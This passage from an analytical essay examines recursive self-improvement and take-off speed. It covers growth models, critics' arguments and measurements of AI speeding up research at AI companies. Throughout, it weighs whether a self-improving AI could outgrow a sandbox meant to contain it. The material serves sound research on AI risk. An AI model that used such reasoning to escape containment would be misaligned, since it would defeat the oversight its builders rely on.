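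The effect of better software on experiments may be a better guide. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs to research then double, so the formula for combining them gives twice the research effort for any value of $\rho$. In that case, the maximum disappears and the condition for runaway growth is again $\lambda > \beta$.

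This doesn't work if each experiment has to be nearly as large as the best model, and the best model keeps using all the available hardware. Davidson replies that over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of experiments that large that anyone could run fell sharply, yet software progress did not slow down. This is a good argument that large experiments matter less than the second estimate suggests, but it doesn't show that very small ones would be enough.

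### Each generation takes time

In the equations so far, an AI benefits from each improvement immediately. In practice, a person or an AI first has to find the improvement, build the new system and check that it works. The generation time is the length of one such cycle.

Ord shows that this delay changes the mathematics. Let $T_n$ be the length of the $n$th generation and $\Delta A_n$ the improvement it brings. His theorem states that $A$ has a vertical asymptote if and only if

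$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite and } \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}.$$

A finite number of finite improvements gives a finite result, so reaching infinity by a particular date takes infinitely many generations before that date. That is possible only if the generation times shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay finite. Generation times of $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac14, \ldots$ shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit. Larger finite improvements can't make up for this.

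The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a process in 1985 that meets the condition. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of making them faster. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total time is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \cdots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

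Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long. The first five doublings still take just under four years. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it now takes a month, as does every doubling after it. The asymptote is gone, but from then on computers become 4,096 times faster every year.

Growth without an asymptote can be even more violent than that. Suppose a generation always takes three months, and each one adds the square of the AI's current ability to that ability. Starting from 1, the sequence is

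$$1,\; 2,\; 6,\; 42,\; 1{,}806,\; 3.3 \text{ million},\; 11 \text{ trillion}.$$

The AI is eleven trillion times better after eighteen months, but its ability is still finite. That self-improvement can't reach infinity is therefore very weak evidence that it is safe. Ord makes the same point with a much milder case. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

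Generation times in AI vary widely. According to Ord, redesigning the tools around a model can take seconds, improving the main training process takes months, and developing a new chipmaking technology takes decades. He expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if the rest of the system stays the same. This fits the experiments where agents rewrote their own scaffolds around a frozen model.

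Eth and Davidson suggest that training itself could get shorter. If software became 30 times more efficient, a developer could use a factor of three to shorten training and the remaining factor of ten to build a larger model. A two-month training run would then take 20 days, and the next one less than a week. If this continued, all the training runs would take 90 days in total. But each step requires another thirtyfold gain, and the calculation leaves out the time needed to find those gains. Liu and colleagues also note that a bigger improvement in one generation need not shorten the next, and that checking each new system may take more resources.

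Ord thinks progress will most likely accelerate as AI replaces slow human work, settle into a fast exponential when generation times can't shrink any further, and level off as the improvements run out. During any of these phases, it would be hard to tell which comes next. If an AI's monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 and then 30 per cent, someone using the equation $dA/dt = kA^r$ would conclude that it was heading for a vertical asymptote, but the same pattern could continue indefinitely without reaching one.

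### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration, which is progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input.

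Better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the research. The strength of the second effect is the product of two elasticities, one for each step. Progress accelerates by itself if the total is greater than 1:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{direct}} + \varepsilon_{\text{algorithms}\to\text{capability}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{capability}\to\text{discovery}} > 1.$$

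In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1, which is why steady progress there has needed more and more researchers. For self-improvement to run away, the effect through AI's own capability has to make up the difference.

To compare this with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition into three factors whose product must be greater than 1.

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assumed that both triple every year, which gives 1.
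2. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score.
3. The response of research effort to capability is the unknown. Since $1 \times 6.5 \times 0.15$ is about 1, it has to be at least 0.15.

One extra point on the index must therefore make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

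They took the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, and assumed that the benefit had been around zero in February 2025, when the best comparable model scored 16 points less than Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, because $1.09^{16} \approx 4$. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become about nine times as productive.

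Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but they call the calculation very rough. The fourfold figure comes from people's estimates of their own productivity, and the researchers think it is probably too high. If so, the true gain per point is even further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI went from little help to a great deal of help, so the latest points may add more than the early ones.

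The threshold is no more certain. It rests on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that it grows tenfold. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent they calculated. But research effort may now be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation shows that AI is probably within about a factor of two of the threshold, but I wouldn't rely on it to tell which side AI is on.

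GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reached a similar conclusion with a different model. In Karthik Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI both to take over new research tasks and to become more efficient at tasks it can already do, and fast progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. He estimated that AI was taking over tasks fast enough, but that its efficiency gains were borderline. When he drew the uncertain numbers at random from plausible ranges, 49 per cent of the draws produced an explosion.

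These estimates may already be out of date. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR has since found AI research at Anthropic to be progressing about twice as fast as in October 2025, mostly because of AI. This doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, since the company was also free to add staff and chips.

Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee that self-improvement continues for long either. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI is good at improving only part of a system. Suppose two necessary steps in training cost the same, and an AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and making that step even cheaper saves almost nothing more. They also think AI progress may accelerate first on tasks whose results are easy to check, such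 as optimising code, and more slowly on tasks that need judgement.

The fuller model includes loops in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. These loops make self-sustaining acceleration easier for a company, but an AI in a sealed sandbox would not have them.

### From years to hours

The argument against sandboxes holds only if self-improvement runs away quickly. Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude of possible software gains would take about 15 years at the past rate of sixfold a year, but only about six months at 30 times that pace, which is close to the maximum in Davidson's example. The table also shows faster rates and a smaller, thousandfold gain in software efficiency.

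| Pace compared with sixfold a year | Thousandfold gain | Twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.9 years | 15 years |
| 30 times | 47 days | 6 months |
| 1,000 times | 34 hours | 5.6 days |
| 10,000 times | 3.4 hours | 14 hours |

A take-off in hours therefore requires software progress thousands of times faster than in the past. In Davidson's formula, $\rho$ would have to be closer to zero than −0.1, because at −0.1 even unlimited thinking speeds up progress only about a thousandfold. The figures also assume that the AI maintains its top speed throughout. If ideas get harder to find while the pace has a fixed maximum, the take-off takes longer.

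Generation times are an even bigger obstacle. For a take-off of ten generations to finish within a day, each generation can take only about two and a half hours on average, including the first, which the original system must carry out with its original abilities. Rewriting some tools can be that quick, but training a leading model takes months, and an AI can't use a faster training method until it has found one.

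People who think a software intelligence explosion is plausible often mean something much slower than a take-off in an afternoon. Davidson put the chance of one at 10 to 40 per cent, despite the limits on computing power, but he defined it as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in under a year. That requires an average pace only about six and a half times the sixfold rate. People who weren't measuring progress closely might well respond too late even at that pace. But his estimate doesn't support a take-off in an afternoon, which would require an AI that can make enormous gains without training a new model, or one that is already far faster than today's systems at training its successor.

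## Why do critics doubt a sudden take-off?

Many critics of fast take-off look at how earlier technologies improved, or at how well AI does real research, and conclude that no single system will suddenly get far ahead of everyone else. They don't rely on estimates of current growth, which put AI near the threshold for runaway self-improvement. Most of them are thinking about companies or whole economies, so even if they are right, their arguments give little assurance that a sandbox will contain a particular system.

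### Many small improvements or a few large ones

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its staff plan to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to make further improvements, and keep the results to themselves until they can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

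The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart was right about which tools would matter, but his team never pulled ahead of others, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among the many people who build and use them.

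Hanson expected a winner to pull far ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, but expected smaller leads when rivals can copy each other's ideas or need each other's products. Early life seems to have eliminated every rival form of life, whereas the gains from farming and industry were spread more evenly. Hanson attributed this more even spread mainly to information leaking more easily.

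Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools didn't change the most important part, the brains of the people using them. In his account, evolution likewise improved organisms for billions of years while hardly changing how evolution itself works. Rare exceptions, such as sex and science, changed the process of improvement and sped it up. An AI that rewrites its own code would have no fixed part doing the improving.

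Hanson argued that if changes to the process matter most, writing and science should have caused the great accelerations in human growth. But few early farmers could write, and what they wrote didn't help farming much. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He added that an AI able to rewrite itself need not have "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes".

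Yudkowsky replied that growth is a poor measure of improvement. Suppose a new type of wolf hunts 20 per cent better but uses 10 per cent more energy. It could replace the old type and still leave fewer wolves overall, because the supply of rabbits is limited. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes his theory harder to test.

Hanson's remark about wisdom has held up well. Nearly half of the rewrites in the Darwin Gödel Machine produced an agent that could no longer edit code. The evidence on his larger claim is mixed. In 2017 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, whose simple design surpassed centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go. Hanson answered that success at one game is weak evidence that a single innovation could bring an advantage at everything. Today's language models partly support both views. Their architecture is simple and general, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but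 much of their ability comes from an enormous stock of human writing, which is closer to what Hanson, who had admired Lenat's Cyc project, had in mind.

Hanson disputed the third premise of the sandbox argument, that the gains compound quickly. For a sealed sandbox, his reasoning also weighs against the second premise, since the AI would be like UberTool without suppliers, customers or rivals to copy. But a model that has read much of what people have written starts with many of their small insights. It also has less to achieve than UberTool, because it would only have to become too capable for its sandbox to contain, which it could do while remaining well behind the rest of the world.

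### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky made a fuller case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report. Its central question is how much extra thinking a mind gains by reinvesting its thinking in improving how it thinks. He treated this as an open problem and looked for evidence in several places, most importantly human evolution.

Over a few million years, our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and large heads make birth dangerous, so natural selection would not have kept favoring larger brains unless each enlargement brought a worthwhile benefit. Yudkowsky inferred that the returns on extra brain size did not fall sharply anywhere between apes and people. He had made a similar point in the debate, observing that selection pressure on our ancestors had been roughly constant and that each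 further step had not taken exponentially more time.

Yudkowsky recognised that better-organised brains may have made additional brain tissue more useful, so the growth in brain size does not show how much size alone contributed.

Reproductive success is also different from ability. Trees in a forest grow tall because their neighbours do, even though all of them would get the same light if they stayed short. If early humans were mainly outwitting each other, selection could have favoured larger brains long after the absolute benefits had become small. The evidence also concerns evolution, an outside process that turned apes into people. It gives some reason to think that step was not very hard, but a self-improving AI would need to take the next steps itself, starting with roughly human abilities.

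Critics can point out that the number of scientific researchers has risen enormously without a matching rise in discoveries. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor guide to what better minds could do, because adding people to a field brings duplication and committees, and no number of chimpanzees could do a physicist's work. His objection is fair if AI becomes more intelligent, but weaker if AI only becomes cheaper and more numerous.

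### A weaker system comes first

Christiano's main argument for gradual take-off is that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. People will put the mediocre one to work, so the world will already be changing faster when the great one arrives.

He also responded to the evidence from apes and humans. He argued that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so a large and easy gain was missed until our ancestors happened upon it. AI developers do want useful systems, and they look for such gains at every stage. A sudden jump would require all of them to have overlooked something both easy and enormously valuable.

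Yudkowsky had already offered a counterexample, the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team built it in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction depended on $k$, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. A reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows if $k$ is above 1. The fifty-seventh and last layer was much like the one before it, but it raised $k$ to about 1.0006, and the reaction began to double every two minutes.

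The reactor illustrates Christiano's argument at least as well. Below the threshold, a pile multiplies the neutrons supplied to it by an average of

$$\frac{1}{1-k},$$

which is 10 when $k = 0.9$ and 100 when $k = 0.99$. Fermi's team measured this multiplication as the pile grew, and so they knew roughly which layer would be enough. The mediocre reactors came first and gave plenty of warning to people with the right instruments.

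This bears on the third premise and on the fifth, which says that the builders' barrier has to hold a system they have never seen. If they have already studied a slightly weaker AI, they have seen something close to the stronger one. But Christiano's argument is about the order in which systems appear. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine each one. If an AI went through all the weaker stages in a single run over a weekend, the stages would come in the order he predicted, but the builders would find only the last one when they returned.

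### How much evidence does an explosion need?

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether anyone has given good reasons to expect an intelligence explosion. The acceleration would have to last long enough to leave people far behind, and he thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence. Chalmers's version of the argument depends on more intelligent systems being proportionately better at designing their successors, and Thorstad finds little support for that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described several ways an AI might improve quickly, such as by reading everything on the internet. But an AI could make most of those gains only once, and an explosion needs a long series of improvements.

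Besides diminishing returns and bottlenecks, Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvement in performance, as in chess and weather forecasting. But whether improvement looks linear depends on the units, which weakens this argument. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly in rating and exponentially in its odds. Intelligence has no natural unit, so one can often make the same progress look linear or exponential. Anyone who predicts that an AI will become a million times more intelligent therefore also needs to explain what they are multiplying.

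Thorstad disputes the third premise, and his criticism applies to an AI in a sandbox as well as to a whole industry. But he is denying that growth would accelerate over a long period, and a sandbox might fail without that. A few one-off gains would be enough if the builders had left only a small safety margin.

Some sceptics rely on evidence that is now out of date. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, uses everyday examples of feedback that doesn't lead to runaway growth. Teachers learn from other teachers, but education doesn't spiral upwards. A factory that spends $10 million a year making widgets might pay $5 million for a process that is 3 per cent more efficient, but at a saving of $300,000 a year, it would take more than 16 years to recover the money. These examples still work, but the essay also judged that AI could do little of the work of AI research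 beyond routine coding, which is no longer true. It sensibly suggested watching for that change.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, wrote that no system had shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement, and that every experiment had levelled off after one or two cycles. The second claim was already too strong, because the Darwin Gödel Machine had made its gains over 80 rounds. The *Hyperagents* experiments of 2026 then produced improvers that were better at building agents for an unfamiliar task. Those gains did level off, so the evidence fits El Louadi's first claim better than his second.

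He also reported that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so annual gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, however fast their abilities improve.

### Naam's case from company data

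More recent data have strengthened the sceptics' case. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimated that the feedback from AI to its own improvement would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expected AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology and acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

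In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith (2026) sums up Naam's reasons for doubting a sudden take-off. AI can automate only short pieces of the research process at OpenAI. Each increase in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the last. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power, and there is no sign yet that progress is accelerating.

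The size of Naam's shortfall is open to dispute, because Cunningham and colleagues had put it at less than a factor of two. His last reason is also contentious. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith counts among the sceptics, found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it was costing more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic.

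Part of the disagreement comes from how progress is measured. Naam's list of objections to his own work includes that the Epoch Capabilities Index might not be the right measure. Steady progress on such an index can be equivalent to exponential growth in training computation. On the similar scale that Ho and colleagues used, leading models gained about 0.55 units a year. By their estimates, achieving the same gain without better algorithms or data would require multiplying training computation by about 26 every year, because $e^{0.55/0.168} \approx 26$. A straight line on the index therefore cannot settle whether returns are diminishing in a sense that matters for a take-off. That also depends on what each additional point enables an AI to do.

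METR uses a different measure, the time a skilled person would need for the tasks an AI can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this time has been doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, leading models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By November 2026, the best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

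*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that charts such as METR's reveal little about real work. Naam compared them with records of AI's performance inside OpenAI and Google, using the length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. A reconstruction based on METR's chart put this length at 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September. His central estimates were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the chart-based figure was 133 and 177 times as long. When he matched the models more carefully, the gaps fell to 33 and 41 times.

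One explanation is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with answers that a computer can check, so the 27 hours might overstate what AI can do. Another, which Naam also lists among the objections, is that some of the tasks people give an AI at work may be impossible. If nobody could do a fifth of them, an AI would have to complete all the rest to reach 80 per cent, so the 12 minutes might understate what AI can do.

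Naam was writing about companies, but his figures matter more in a sandbox, where no colleague can fix a failed experiment. Suppose a day's research has 40 twelve-minute tasks, and the AI gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. If it never noticed a mistake, its chance of finishing the day without one would be $0.8^{40}$, or about 1 in 7,500. An AI that tests its work and tries again would do far better, so the result depends largely on how many of its mistakes it can detect by itself.

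### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

Detecting mistakes is also central to Eryk Salvaggio's criticism in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). He asks what the "self" that improves is. When Anthropic announced in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged, people there were still choosing the goals and judging the results. If the improving system includes those people, we can learn little from its progress about what the model could do without them.

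Salvaggio attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to a training method that rewards a model when a computer can verify its answer. He accepts that the abilities are real, but doubts that they extend to deciding what is worth studying. He also expects a closed system to converge, because agents with the same training tend to have the same ideas. He compares the result to the howl of a microphone placed too close to its speaker.

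His best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference, without showing them the papers. The agents had to design and run their own studies, and the papers' authors then graded the results. The agents could handle the technical setup of an experiment, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed.

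The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people can specify well enough to hand over. People would still do the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks, and would continue to limit the pace of progress. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding agents and computing power to a problem will bring more repetition, and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

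The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that AI research has many measures of success that a computer can check. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. A method that helps with one of these often helps with much else. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images. Patel therefore thinks an AI that is good only at AI research could still produce successors with much broader abilities. He expects superintelligence by 2030, which would be very fast by most standards but still take years.

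The "self" is easy to define in a sealed sandbox because it is everything the builders put inside. Salvaggio's objection to the second premise is therefore stronger here than for a company, because the AI cannot ask a person which of two research directions looks more promising, and nobody is there to do Narayanan's work between tasks. Several of Patel's measures would still be available, since a sandbox can contain unseen text, new games and open problems. An AI would probably improve at whatever those measures reward, but with a growing risk that the measures stop reflecting the abilities it needs.

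Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, considers the time that each check takes. In his model, an agent tests one idea after another. With probability $\beta$ it deliberately picks a productive idea, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction $r$ of the ideas are productive. The chance that any one test is of a productive idea is therefore

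$$p = r + \beta(1-r),$$

and a more intelligent agent is faster in proportion to its higher $p$. If $\beta$ is 0.9 for one agent and 0.1 for the other, the better agent is only 1.7 times as fast when half of the ideas are productive. Even when almost none are, it is at most 9 times as fast. Intelligence saves the agent from wasted tests, but it doesn't make a test any quicker. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose the best available idea took 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, and 902 when each test took a hundred times longer.

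The model leaves out the possibility that a more intelligent AI might think of better ideas and devise quicker tests. Its main lesson is still plausible for chemistry or manufacturing, where experiments can't be rushed. But it gives little reason to think a sandbox is safe from self-improvement, because many software tests need only a computer, and Luuk accepts that purely digital work can go much faster. His argument better explains why an AI would struggle to invent new physical technology overnight, whether or not it was in a sandbox.

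### A new algorithm that needs little computing power

Nearly all of the recent criticism assumes that future AI will resemble today's language models. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Byrnes defends something closer to Yudkowsky's original picture of a lone system. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of algorithm that nobody has discovered yet, rather than from language models.

Byrnes takes the human brain as proof that such an algorithm is possible, since people invented language, farming and science without anyone to copy them from. He thinks the cortex does this with a fairly simple, general learning method, and that a computer could use a similar one with, in his words, "frighteningly little" training computation. He guessed that once such a system did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research.

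If 30 person-years of research were enough, a hundred copies of an AI, each working at ten times human speed, would finish in about 11 days. This assumes that the work divides neatly and that experiments cause no delays, so it is closer to a lower limit than a forecast. Byrnes also thinks that take-off could be sharp without recursive self-improvement, because the algorithm would keep learning.

This version of fast take-off suits the sandbox argument best. It would need neither new chips nor fresh human data, which removes the main objections to the second premise. The important discovery might belong to a small group, so Hanson's large community of toolmakers would matter less. Christiano's mediocre predecessor would still exist, but it might be less useful than the language models of the day, and few people would pay attention to it. The builders would then have designed their barrier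 with no experience of anything similar, as the fifth premise requires.

A strict limit on computing power would still help. If the new algorithm were no more efficient than the brain, it would need about $10^{24}$ operations for the equivalent of thirty years of human learning. Ten thousand modern AI chips could do that in 28 hours, and a hundred chips would take about four months. The capped sandbox described earlier, with two trillion operations a second, would take about 16,000 years. Byrnes's scenario is therefore most worrying for a sandbox with a data centre's worth of hardware, unless the algorithm is far more efficient than the brain.

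One objection is that if such an algorithm existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes replies that every discovery has to happen at some time, and that a method can remain undiscovered until shortly before it has enormous effects. This is true, but it isn't evidence that such an algorithm exists.

His essay predates the most impressive results of 2026, when language models solved famous open problems in mathematics. According to Patel, whom Smith quotes, one model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. These results make it harder to argue that language models will stall well short of superintelligence. They don't rule out a more efficient method, and AI might discover one.

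Byrnes's view would gain support if a small system learned broad skills from its own experience, with no human text and far less computation than a language model needs. Wiemann and colleagues' invented universes would make a good test, since the best current models have trouble with hidden causes even after training on text about centuries of physics. The evidence would be stronger if a program went from failing almost all such tests to passing most of them within weeks, on the same hardware. Neither result would show that the program had any reason to look beyond its sandbox, and the legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that an AI would want to improve itself at all.

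## Is AI speeding up its own development now?

The leading AI companies now use AI every day to help develop their next models, so AI can contribute to its own improvement without wanting to. How much of the work AI does is fairly easy to measure, but the argument against sandboxes depends more on how much sooner the next model arrives as a result, which is much harder to find out.

### Counting code

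The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counted the lines in its production code that its records could trace to Claude. This count probably understates Claude's share, because the records have gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

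Infobae later reported, citing Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. This may not be comparable with the earlier figure of 80 per cent, which excluded scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's leaders had already put the share at 90 per cent or more by including them.

The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and there are several reasons to agree.

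Much of the extra code that AI writes is work nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so Claude didn't save it four years of research. Claude may also use more lines than a person would for the same job. Some of the code may not be worth keeping even if it works. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that the maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

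Writing code is only part of research. Someone also has to decide what to test, wait for the results and work out what they mean. Anthropic has found that human review has become a bottleneck since Claude began producing so much code.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, thinks that one can still learn a good deal from the eightfold figure. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he argues, coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. A simple version of such a model shows why. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day coding, and that research output is

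$$Y = \sqrt{\text{code} \times \text{other work}}.$$

Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ times the output. Suppose instead that code is useless without a matching amount of other work. Even if coding took no time, a researcher who did the other work all day would only double it, so any code beyond twice the old amount would be wasted.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. A reader of Kwa's post replied that making code easier to produce might let a company test more product ideas without making good ideas any more common. The later figure of 45 times as much code supports these doubts. With it, the same formula gives 6.7 times the output, far above what Anthropic's staff had claimed for themselves a few months before, so the newest lines of code are probably worth less than the old ones.

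### Asking the researchers

Cunningham and colleagues used a fourfold gain in productivity in their calculation. That figure was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, and it is the gain from working with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, over working without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial described by the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, METR studied 16 experienced software developers on 246 real tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had sped them up. Partly because of such findings, METR concluded in May 2026 that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff was of little use as evidence about risk. The survey's sample was also small,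 and METR criticised how Anthropic had framed the questions.

Today's tools are far better than those of early 2025, but repeating the trial has become difficult. METR reported in February 2026 that developers were leaving out tasks they would hate to do without AI. AI helps most with those tasks, so a trial without them underestimates the benefit.

### Can AI decide what to try?

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up some code that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so this result is no reason to expect a 52-fold gain on a real training run. But it is far larger than the fourfold gain that takes a skilled person four to eight hours.

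In that test, people set the goal and the scoring method. Anthropic has also given a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of it in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computation. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

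Anthropic then looked at judgement in everyday research. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestions from the best model of November 2025 in 51 per cent of cases, and those from Mythos Preview in April 2026 in 64 per cent. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

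*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) more directly compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. Compared with the best expert attempt on each task, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

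Using a fixed coding agent helps separate the choice of experiments from programming skill. It also means the result does not show how well Opus 5.5 would do a large part of the job: building the experiments, finding the bug behind a strange result and keeping a long project running. The model also did not have to choose which eight problems to study.

AI does less well when it has to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which is unrelated to TasteVal, a model is given 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right 60 per cent of the time at its best setting. Guessing would be right half the time, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree with the answers 77 per cent of the time.

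Anthropic's broadest figure, from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, is an estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude did this under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may not judge fairly what counts as leading. Even an exact figure would not measure the speed of research. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and did not help with the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

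OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In September the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, but the company expects a smaller increase in the overall pace of progress, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

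OpenAI updated its account in November under the subtitle *The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks involving inference (running finished models).

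### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the whole process is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

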